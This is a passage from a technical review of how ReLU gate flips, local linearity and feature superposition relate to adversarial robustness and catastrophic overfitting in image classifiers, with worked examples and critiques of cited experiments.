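The exact solution cannot show what gradient descent finds in a deep network. Deep networks are usually trained with early stopping, and the MNIST results suggest that a network can be useful because training stopped before the optimum. At realistic sizes the shallow solution is not exact either, because its error depends on which patterns are sampled instead of on the initial weights.

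Ergen and Pilanci's *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) gives a convex version of a three-layer convolutional network. This version has a separate set of vectors for each combination of a first-layer pattern and a second-layer pattern, and it constrains the gates in both layers. The number of unknowns therefore grows with the product of the two pattern counts. Bai and colleagues discuss extending their robust version to more complex networks, and Yin and Lesage-Landry leave deep networks to future work.

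In principle, the robust constraint extends to any depth. If no gate in the earlier layers can flip, the input of a later neuron is linear in x, so the same ε‖·‖₁ condition applies. But the constraint would then have to hold for every neuron in every layer at every training example, which is much stricter than in the two-layer case.

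## Measurements of activation patterns in trained deep networks

The closed formulas for attacks assume that the ReLU gates stay fixed as the input changes, and the convergence proofs for wide networks assume that they stay nearly fixed as the weights change. Measurements on trained deep networks can test both assumptions.

### How many gates an attack flips in a random layer

As in the very wide networks above, a perturbation that does not depend on a layer's random weights flips a share of the gates equal to the angle between the clean and perturbed inputs, divided by π. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 and a length of about 30. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the image by 0.0314 × √3,072 = 1.74. If the change is perpendicular to the image, the angle is about 0.058 radians, so 1.8% of the gates flip, or about 18 in a layer of 1,000 neurons.

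The share of gates that flip depends on preprocessing. Many training pipelines subtract the average pixel value, which leaves images with a typical length of about 14 and raises the share to 4%. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives a small patch, so the formula applies to each patch separately. In a dark patch with pixel values around 0.1, about 10% of the gates flip.

An attacker who knows the weights can flip about 99% of the gates within the budget if each gate gets its own perturbation, so the condition that guarantees fixed gates fails almost everywhere. A perturbation that matches the signs of one neuron's weights changes that neuron's input by ε‖w‖₁, which is about 77 for Gaussian weights, while the input has a typical size of 30. But no single perturbation can align with thousands of random weight vectors at once, so a gradient attack on a wide random layer flips only a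 few per cent of the gates.

This calculation covers only the first layer before training. Later layers receive activations that the earlier layers may have amplified, and trained weights are not random.

### Exact counts of the regions that an attack crosses

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that finds every gate flip along a straight line between two inputs. The input to each first-layer neuron changes at a constant rate along the line, so one division gives the point where its gate flips. These points cut the line into pieces on which the first layer is linear, so the same calculation finds the flips in the second layer, and so on. The number of pieces can grow as the layer width raised to the power of the number of layers, but in practice most gates never flip along the line, and the algorithm often takes seconds on networks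 with more than 60,000 neurons.

The line from a black image to a CIFAR-10 test image passes through an average of 2,583 linear pieces in a small convolutional network and 14,065 in a large one. If the pieces were evenly spread, a perturbation of length 1.74 would cross about 150 of them in the small network and 800 in the large one.

They then counted the pieces along the line between a test image and an FGSM version that the network misclassified, and divided the count by the line's length. The attack direction generally crossed more pieces than a random direction of the same length. On one of their two image datasets, the median ratio of attack-direction to random-direction pieces was 1.36 for ordinary networks, 1.22 for networks trained against PGD, and 0.98 for networks trained with DiffAI, a method that trains on computed bounds for the whole set of perturbations. Robustly trained networks,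 especially the DiffAI ones, had up to five times fewer pieces per unit of distance than ordinary networks.

Sotoudeh and Thakur argue that this refutes Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, which relies on networks being close to linear. The count alone can't show that, because one flip among tens of thousands of gates may hardly change the gradient. They also compared the gradient at the image with the gradient in each piece on the way to the adversarial example, and found an average relative difference of more than 250%. This measure becomes very large when the gradient at the image is small, so it may overstate how much the gradient changes. Still, an attack formula that uses only the gates at the clean image would be inaccurate for these networks.

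Cheng and colleagues found that their formulas became only a few per cent less accurate when gates were allowed to change. However, their attacks were probably much weaker, and their networks had already been adversarially trained, which seems to matter a great deal.

### What adversarial training penalises while the gates hold

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, worked out what a deep network minimises if its gates do stay fixed under attack. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. With fixed gates, f(x + δ) − f(x) = Jδ exactly. Suppose that the attack tries to make this change as large as possible, measured in an ℓq norm, with a perturbation whose ℓp norm is at most ε. The largest change is

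ε × max of ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖_p = 1

The maximum is the operator norm of J, which measures how strongly J can stretch an input. Adversarial training with this attack therefore adds a penalty on the operator norm at each training example. For a network with one output, J is a single row r. Under an ℓ∞ budget its operator norm is ‖r‖₁, so the penalty is ε‖r‖₁.

Their theorem requires that the whole set of allowed perturbations lie inside one linear cell and that the attack's step size go to infinity. Each attack step then becomes a step of the power method, which finds the direction a matrix stretches most by repeatedly multiplying by the matrix and its transpose. The theorem also uses a loss on the difference between the clean and attacked outputs instead of the usual cross-entropy.

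The result gives one reason single-step attacks are weak. One step of the power method approximates the most-stretched direction poorly when J has many rows, so Roth and colleagues argue that single-step training cannot protect a network against multi-step attacks. In a two-layer network with one output, J has only one row, so this reason does not apply and only gate flips can make FGSM fail.

### Flat regions around the training data

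Roth and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network and a WideResNet-28-10. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and training with an explicit penalty on the operator norm of J at each example. The penalty made networks as robust as adversarial training did. A penalty on the norms of the weight matrices, which does not depend on the data, made little difference.

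They also moved test images increasing distances in random and adversarial directions, and measured how far the last hidden layer departed from its linear approximation. In adversarially trained networks, the approximation stayed good out to roughly the training budget, even in the adversarial direction, while in ordinary networks it broke down at much smaller distances. They used the smallest budget at which attacks fooled the ordinary network on almost every input, so the result does not show how far the approximation would hold after training with larger budgets.

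A direct measurement of the gates supported this. Adversarial training increased the share of gates that kept their state under noise around test images, but made no difference around random points in the input space. The enlarged cells therefore surround the data, which is where they must be for the closed formulas to apply.

The network can be almost linear within the perturbation budget even if some gates switch. Roth and colleagues note that their equivalence holds approximately wherever the Jacobian is nearly constant, which is a much larger region than a single cell. This weaker condition is the important one for a formula that uses the slopes at the clean input.

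### Why adversarial training makes the assumption more accurate

The two-neuron network from the first section, f(x) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), shows one reason. At x = (0.3, −0.05) with the label +1, the second neuron is off, so ordinary training on x gives its weights no gradient and leaves its boundary where it is. The worst perturbation within a budget of 0.1 moves x to (0.2, 0.05), where the neuron is on and lowers the score. One small training step on that point (learning rate times loss slope equal to 0.1) moves the neuron's weights from (0, 1) to (−0.02, 0.995). Its input then falls from −0.050 to −0.056 at x and from 0.050 to 0.046 at the attacked point. Repeated steps push the boundary out of the attacker's reach.

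Adversarial training mainly removes the flips that make the attack stronger than the linear formula predicts. It removes fewer of the flips that help the defender by limiting the fall in the score. This happens when a neuron with a positive output weight switches off under attack, as ReLU(x₁) did at x₁ = 0.05.

In deep networks, a smaller Jacobian also means that a perturbation changes the inputs of later neurons less, so fewer of those inputs cross zero.

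The training attack has to be strong enough to reach the harmful flips. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined a local linearity measure for the loss ℓ:

γ(ε, x) = max over allowed δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

γ is the largest error that the linear approximation of the loss makes within the budget. The networks were WideResNet-28-10s trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and different numbers of PGD steps in the training attack. γ was of order 10 with one or two steps and of order 0.1 with four or more. For comparison, a classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. Frozen gates are therefore a reasonable approximation for networks trained against multi-step attacks, but a bad one for some networks trained against single-step attacks.

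### Gates settle before weights in many networks

The wide-network proofs predict that the share of gates that ever flip during training shrinks as the width grows. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, measured how gates behave in networks of ordinary size. After every training batch, they recorded the average size of the weight update and the share of gates that had flipped since the previous batch on a fixed set of validation examples. They smoothed both curves, rescaled each to run from about 0 to 1, and averaged them over the run. The ratio of the weight average to the gate average is above 1 when gate flips decline sooner than weight updates.

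| Networks | Ratio of weight change to gate change |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, four datasets | 0.71 to 1.23 |
| LeNet5 and AlexNet | 3.15 to 3.6 |
| ResNet34 | 1.12 and 1.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2 and 3.2 |
| XLNet, RoBERTa and T5 (language transformers) | 1.7 to 3.5 |
| GPT-2 | 12 |
| Vision transformers | 7.2 to 11 |

The average over all 18 runs is 3.85, but the median is about 2.7, and six runs are below 1.5. The fully connected networks, which most resemble the theoretical models, average almost exactly 1, so their gates and weights settled at about the same pace. On MNIST the gates settled more slowly than the weights.

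Part of the ratio probably reflects how the weights move. Pérez-Corral and colleagues trained all the transformers at a constant learning rate with AdamW, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the updates need not shrink as the gradient does. In the GPT-2 run the average for the weights was 0.97, which means the weight updates stayed close to their peak size until the end. The gates did settle, but the ratio makes them look faster than it would if the weights had settled too.

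The measurement also compares neighbouring batches, so gates that flip slowly but steadily in one direction would produce a low score and could still end up far from where they started. Pérez-Corral and colleagues proved that, for almost every input and setting of the weights, the pattern stays the same under a small enough change in the weights. The proof puts no lower limit on how small that change must be, so it does not show that real training steps are small enough to preserve the pattern.

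These results give some support to a theory that freezes the gates late in training, at a pattern the network has already learned. They don't support freezing the gates at random initial values, because gates changed a lot in the early phase. All 18 runs used ordinary training, but in adversarial training the tangent kernel of ResNet-18 changed sharply again after a cut in the learning rate, so gates that have settled may start changing again.

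### How much of the classification the gates carry

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, found that a network's predictions depend heavily on its gates. They split each neuron's output into its sign and its size. In a ReLU network, the signs are the activation pattern.

The simplest test used only the signs in the last hidden layer, classifying each test image by a vote among the training images whose signs matched best. Across 540 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this vote was nearly as accurate as the full network. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the gap in accuracy was below three points for sufficiently wide and deep networks, but large for narrow or shallow ones.

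They also reversed the signs of 20% of the neurons in every layer of trained networks, and accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. When they instead replaced the size of every activation with a random number and forced the original signs in every layer, ResNet-18 kept 93% to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but fully connected ReLU networks on SVHN lost about 36 percentage points of accuracy.

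The 20% result is weak evidence about adversarial attacks. Göring and colleagues reversed the signs of activations at random and kept their magnitudes, so strongly active neurons changed as often as weak ones. An attack mostly flips gates whose inputs are already near zero, and a ReLU neuron that crosses zero changes its output only slightly at first. Reversing the sign of an active ReLU neuron would also make its output negative, which a ReLU cannot produce.

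In their last experiment, which bears more directly on frozen gates, they added a training penalty that pushed apart the activation patterns of images from the same class. With SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, a network reached 97% training accuracy on SVHN, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%. Networks evidently need to learn activation patterns that images of a class share, and a network whose gates keep their random initial values cannot learn them. This evidence comes from small image datasets and ordinary training. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also have changed other properties of the network.

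### Single-step attacks and the loss of local linearity

Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness that can occur in single-step adversarial training, is closely tied to the gates. FGSM solves the linearised attack problem exactly, so it finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant across the perturbation budget. If the gradient changes within the budget, FGSM may produce a harmless perturbation, and training on harmless perturbations does not make a network robust.

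One gate is enough to cause this. Take one input coordinate, an example at x = 0.5 with the label +1, and a budget of 0.1. Let the network be

f(x) = 10x − 4.8 + a ReLU(0.46 − x)

The first term comes from a neuron that is active at every input within the perturbation budget. The second neuron is inactive at x = 0.5, so the gradient there is 10 and FGSM moves the input to 0.4, whatever the value of a.

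| Output weight a | Score at x = 0.5 | Score at 0.46 | Score at the FGSM point, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 10 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 20 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

If training changes only a, every FGSM step raises it, because the second neuron is on at 0.4. Once a is 20, the score bends back upwards between 0.46 and 0.4. The network then classifies the FGSM example correctly and with more confidence than the clean one, but it still gets the point 0.46 wrong. With multi-step training on the true worst case, the worst point moves to 0.46 as soon as a passes 10. The second neuron contributes nothing there, so a stops growing and the score is flat between 0.4 and 0.46.

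### What Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked local linearity through such a collapse. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine between the loss gradients at x and x + η, where η is uniform random noise within the ℓ∞ budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and is close to 0 if the gradients are nearly orthogonal. In the one-neuron example, it is 1 for a below 10 and 0.4 for a = 20, because at a = 20 the gradient reverses on 30% of the interval.

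When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255, its test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23. At the same time, its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment dropped sharply. Before then, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss, so FGSM had been almost as strong an attack as PGD.

The gate calculation explains why FGSM works well at the start of training. For a wide two-layer network with random weights, the cosine between the gradients at two inputs is about 1 minus the share of gates that differ. Uniform noise within a budget of 8/255 has a length of about 1.0 and flips about 1.1% of the gates at a random start, so the cosine is about 0.99. The network is therefore nearly linear within the budget, and FGSM can fail only after training changes that.

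Catastrophic overfitting does not require a deep network, which makes it a good subject for theory about shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, and found that even one filter could make the network highly non-linear within the perturbation budget.

They also tested whether starting FGSM from a random point prevents the collapse by making the perturbations more varied, as it had seemed to. Variety was not the important factor, because PGD training worked equally well when they forced every perturbation to a corner of the budget, with 50.6% robust accuracy against 50.5% for standard PGD.

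Instead, the random start makes the perturbation shorter. For a step of α from a uniform random point, the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation is at most

√d × √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

At ε = 8/255 and the recommended α = 1.25ε, this is about the length of a plain FGSM perturbation of 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and early stopping reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with a random start and 36.4% with the full step of 8/255. Shorter steps cross fewer boundaries, so the linear approximation holds better. But a random start raised the largest ε at which training worked only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

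### Training the network to stay linear

If the collapse comes from lost linearity, penalising non-linearity should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's regulariser, GradAlign, adds a loss term that penalises low gradient alignment. In their comparison of fast methods, FGSM with GradAlign was the only one that avoided catastrophic overfitting at large budgets.

Qin and colleagues penalise the linearity error γ directly, together with the change in loss that the gradient predicts. Their reason is a simple inequality. For every allowed δ,

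|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

so a network with a small gradient and a small γ has a small loss under attack. Finding the point where linearity fails most still takes a few gradient steps, but fewer than an ordinary training attack needs. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-8, their network fell from 54.2% to 51.1% robust accuracy when they replaced a weak attack with a very strong one. A comparable adversarially trained network fell from 56.8% to 48.8%. These networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, so they had no gates, and the results concern the linearity of the loss only.

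Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, reduced the computation to that of a single-step attack. They found that the linearity error jumped when FGSM training collapsed but stayed negligible for the multi-step method TRADES. Their method, SEAT, adds this error to the loss during both the attack and the weight update. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at 8/255. "Flooding" is an addition that keeps the training loss from falling below a set level.

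| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Minutes per epoch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3 | 80 |
| FGSM, random start | 78.0% | 45.1% | 41.5% | 1.3 | 30 |
| GradAlign | 79.5% | 46.8% | 44.1% | 3.3 | 30 |
| SEAT | 79.4% | 49.6% | 44.3% | 1.5 | 30 |
| SEAT with flooding | 78.9% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 1.5 | 30 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 78.0% | 43.9% | 43.4% | 5.4 | 100 |
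| TRADES | 81.0% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 13.2 | 100 |

Li and Yu claim that SEAT matches ten-step training with 3% of the computation. Part of the saving comes from running fewer epochs, since each SEAT epoch takes about 11% as much computation as a TRADES epoch. SEAT's robust accuracy is about five points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with half a point for seven-step PGD training. Some of its apparent robustness therefore comes from gradients that make PGD less effective, which suggests that the penalty does not remove all the non-linearity.

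### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work takes the breakdown of local linearity as given and examines what the network learns instead. Lin (2025), in the thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the onset of the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which fail to mislead the classifier. The FGSM example at a = 20 above is one of these, since its loss is lower than the clean example's. Suppressing such examples prevented the collapse. Lin also attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let a network resist the training attack without becoming robust, and disrupts them by perturbing the weights during training.

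*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a planted pattern. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation is the trigger. This could plausibly explain the jump in FGSM accuracy, because a network that recognises the perturbation can classify attacked images better than before.

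*SORA* (2026) sorts the many remedies by type, including random noise, regularisation and adaptive step sizes. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) also lists methods that start the attack from earlier perturbations and methods that remove label information during training.

In the newest account, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved the weights and their moving average every 100 batches. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% PGD accuracy throughout. With checkpoints every 50 batches, the cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before the robustness did, so the loss of linearity came first. Images with the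 smallest margins tended to lose their robustness earliest.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. For checkpoints after the collapse, PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77% along the line, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. Pan concludes that gradient noise makes the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss, and proposes resetting the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images drops too far. A stronger single-step method had collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With the resets, it never collapsed and reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

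The noise explanation fits that stronger method better than plain FGSM training. Pan acknowledges that in plain FGSM training the drift has a consistent direction and eventually shifts the average too, and that resetting fails there. The one-neuron example predicts a consistent direction, because each FGSM step rewards the neuron that bends the function back.

The flat training loss is harder to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's result, where FGSM accuracy doubled during the collapse. This is possibly because averaged weights often fit better than current ones, so the line may start from an unusually low loss that hides the gain. A single-layer convolutional network would be a good test, since one could count every flipped gate and track the FGSM loss batch by batch without averaging.

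## Experiments with toy networks that pack many features into few neurons

In the feature-purification proof, the hidden weights become mixtures of features even though every feature could have its own neuron. Real networks may have far fewer neurons than features, and some researchers suspect that this shortage helps cause adversarial examples. They test the idea on networks small enough that they can see from the weights how the hidden layer represents each feature.

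### More features than hidden units

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has hidden units. Each feature is a direction in the space of hidden activations. When there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles, so reading out one feature also picks up part of the others. This interference does little harm if features are sparse (zero on most inputs), because overlapping features are then rarely active together.

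Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the toy model that later work uses. In the version of Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, the input x has 100 features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. A hidden layer of 20 units computes h = Wx, and the network tries to reconstruct its input:

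x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimises the mean squared error between x′ and x. The column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the overlap between features i and j is Wᵢ·Wⱼ, the (i, j) entry of WᵀW. Unlike the two-layer classifiers of the earlier sections, this network has linear hidden units, applies ReLU to its outputs, and reconstructs its input instead of classifying it.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

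| Input | Hidden value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.9, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The network makes no errors when only one feature is active. But raising the second feature from 0 to 0.1 lowers the output for the first by 0.1, which could not happen if each feature had its own unit.

With many features, small interferences add up. Suppose 100 features have directions of length 1, spread evenly over the 20 hidden dimensions. The squared overlaps of one feature with all 100 (including itself) then sum to 100/20 = 5, so its typical overlap with each other feature is about 0.2. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.1 can move that feature's output by 0.1 × √5 = 0.22 if its ReLU is active. This perturbation changes the feature itself by only 0.045 and each of the others by about 0.009. Without superposition, a perturbation of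 the same length could move the output by at most 0.1. The square of the largest possible change grows in proportion to the number of features per hidden unit.

### Changing superposition to change robustness

Superposition causes less interference when features are sparser, so Elhage and colleagues used sparsity to control how much superposition occurred. They limited attacks to 10% of the average input length. Gradient attacks often failed because the output gates were closed on most inputs and gave no gradient, as happened with FGSM in the two-neuron example. The researchers instead computed the best attack on each output from the weights and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per hidden unit.

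Gorton and Lewis repeated this with 30 networks, lowering the share of active features from 100% to 10%. They estimated the number of features per hidden unit by dividing the sum of the squared weights by the number of hidden units. This works because a learned feature has a weight column of length about 1. (Their printed formula divides by the number of features instead, which would keep the measure from rising much above 1.) Using the attack of Elhage and colleagues, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between this measure and vulnerability.

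The main attack added a little noise to the input, to open some gates, and then took one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip at the sparsity where features settle into opposite pairs, like the two features in the table above. The paper does not explain the dip. One possible reason is that a feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has fewer ways to affect it.

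Sparsity is an imperfect control because varying it also changes the data. The attack budget is about 0.58 when all features are active and 0.18 when a tenth are, and the number of open gates changes too. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect, since closed gates block attacks, but they do not test this separately.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the width of the hidden layer as a cleaner control. Their linear network had to identify which of k groups of inputs had the largest sum after compressing the input into m hidden units. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. With m = k, all 1,000 attempts at each attack budget failed. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as k grew.

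The zero is partly a result of the task, because an uncompressed network can compute the sums exactly. Any perturbation that changes its answer therefore also changes the correct answer. Nobody knows the correct function for classifying images, so removing superposition from an image classifier would not guarantee the same result.

Their results on transfer are less easily explained by how the toy model was built. They trained networks from different random seeds and varied how strongly the input features were correlated. Strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement of feature directions, and 98% of the attacks made for one network worked on another. With independent features, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred.

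### Training the toy network on attacks

Gorton and Lewis then tested causation in the opposite direction. They trained new networks at the same sparsities for 150,000 steps, weighting the losses on clean and attacked inputs equally. The adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per hidden unit at a given sparsity. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large after ordinary training as after adversarial training.

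Because both kinds of training use the same data, this comparison avoids the main problem with sparsity. It shows that training on attacks lowers the measured superposition in this toy model, but not that the lower superposition makes the networks robust. Many of the networks trained on attacks were more robust than ordinary networks with the same number of features per unit, so something else must also have changed. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

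The researchers describe this result as the first evidence they know of that robustness affects superposition. But Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried adversarial training in 2022 and found that it reduced superposition. Removing superposition completely took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length, which Elhage and colleagues considered unreasonable.

### Which features disappear

The measure of superposition can fall either because a network stops representing some features or because it keeps them all but shrinks the weights. If all 100 columns of W had a squared length of 0.8 instead of 1, the measure would fall from 5 features per unit to 4, even if the network still represented every feature.

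Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, at sparsities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. He counted a feature as dropped if its column in the weight matrix had a length below 0.01. As Gorton and Lewis had found, adversarially trained networks had lower superposition than ordinary ones. They also dropped more features at all four sparsities.

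Elimadi first tried to identify the dropped features by their interference, and reports that they overlapped more harmfully with other features than the retained ones did. This evidence is weak. He rescaled the columns to full length before measuring overlaps, including dropped columns that training had shrunk almost to zero, whose directions may mean little. His formula also uses WWᵀ, which compares hidden units, instead of WᵀW, which compares features.

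The second experiment is more convincing because he decided in advance which features were non-robust. He multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. This loosely follows Li and Li's patch model, in which robust features are strong and rare while non-robust ones are weak and common. At every sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. Ordinary networks at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90 dropped none.

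The size of the attack helps explain this result. In Elimadi's data an active feature lies between S and 1 before scaling, so at a sparsity of 0.90 an active weak feature is about 0.19 and an active strong one about 5.7. The attack budget, 10% of the average input length, is about 0.95. An attacker can therefore add five times a weak feature's normal value, or fake many weak features at once, but can change a strong feature by only about 17%. The hidden layer carries almost no reliable information about the weak features, and representing them only adds interference.

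However, the weak features are also 30 times smaller, so ignoring one adds about 900 times less squared error than ignoring a strong one. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the network dropped them because they were fragile or because ignoring them added little to the loss. The original model of Elhage and colleagues has an importance weight for each feature, so a test could multiply the loss on weak features by 900 and see whether adversarial training still removes them.

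In the first experiment, adversarial training removed some features even though all of them came from the same distribution, so fragile features are not the full explanation. Elimadi attributes the extra dropping to distinct classes of feature, which those data do not contain. He chose the four sparsities because adversarially trained networks consistently drop more features in that range. Below about 0.70 both kinds of network drop most features, and above 0.98 both keep them all.

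Superposition also persists in the second experiment because the 30 remaining features outnumber the 20 hidden units, though they could fit without much interference. Twenty of them could form ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along a shared dimension, and the other ten could each have their own dimension.

### Estimating superposition in image classifiers

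Researchers don't know the true features of a trained image classifier, so they estimate superposition with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations using only a few active units at a time from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each unit corresponds to one feature.

Gorton and Lewis used public ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained autoencoders eight times as wide as the layer, with 8, 16 or 32 units active at once. The more robust the network, the smaller the reconstruction error at a given number of active units. They reason that a layer with more superposition has more features to reconstruct, so a smaller error indicates less superposition. (They give the last stage 2,048 channels, but a ResNet-18 has 512 there, so they have probably misreported either the widths or the network.)

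Gorton and Lewis say they have no other hypothesis for the smaller error. A simpler one is that robust training may confine the activations to fewer directions. If a layer's activations all lay in a 32-dimensional subspace, an autoencoder with 32 active units could reconstruct them perfectly, whether or not the layer used superposition. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations, but this does not remove a difference in the number of directions.

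The autoencoder's units also may not be the network's features at all. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder units were active on 100,000 clean and attacked images:

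| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

A September 2025 correction fixed a plotting error that had exaggerated the differences. PGD nearly triples the number of autoencoder units needed in the last stage, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But the count alone doesn't establish this, because an autoencoder may also need more units when attacked images produce activations unlike those it was trained on.

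### Evidence that adversarial training can add features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, and found that it does not. They measured the share pᵢ of the total activation that belongs to each autoencoder unit, and computed

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is the effective number of features. If four units share the activation equally, F is 4, and if one has 97% and the others 1% each, F is 1.2. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

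They trained fully connected and convolutional networks and ResNet-18 against PGD, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. The effect depended on how hard the task was for the network:

- With two classes, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its starting value. With ten classes, F fell by up to 60%.
- In single-layer networks on MNIST, F fell when there were 8 hidden units and rose when there were 512, even with ten classes.
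- In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. The rise vanished when they cut the width to a quarter.

This does not necessarily conflict with the other experiments. Twenty units are severely short of capacity for 100 features, and a ResNet-18 may be too for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Bereska and colleagues would predict a reduction in both cases. But their results contradict the general claim that robustness requires giving up superposition, because wide networks became more robust while F increased.

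F rises when a network uses the same features more evenly, as in the example with four units, even if no new feature appears. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that F depends on the autoencoder's settings, and recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way. They also found patterns that their account doesn't explain, such as F rising under weak attacks and falling under stronger ones.

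### Interventions on deep networks

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real classifier. Stevinson and colleagues came closer by inserting a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, which forces the class directions to overlap. They then tested whether attacks that turn one class into another also shift the scores of unrelated classes, as predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the layer had 2 units and 0.16 when it had 10.

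Much of this follows automatically from the two-unit layer. All ten class scores depend on just two numbers, so an attack that raises one score must move the others in a nearly fixed pattern. The correlation also describes the form of the attacks, not how easily they succeed. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

Overlap between classes does not seem to be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability in practice. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 units in its last hidden layer for only ten classes, yet ordinary training leaves it with almost no robust accuracy. If superposition is responsible, the overlapping features must be in earlier layers, where only autoencoders can currently estimate them. Bereska and colleagues propose changing the architecture to limit superposition in those layers and then measuring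 robustness, but they have not run the experiment.

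## How predictions are tested on deep networks

A proof about a two-layer network implies nothing by itself about a ResNet, so researchers need experiments to justify extending it. They have used several designs, which differ greatly in how strongly a positive result supports the extension.

### What each design can establish

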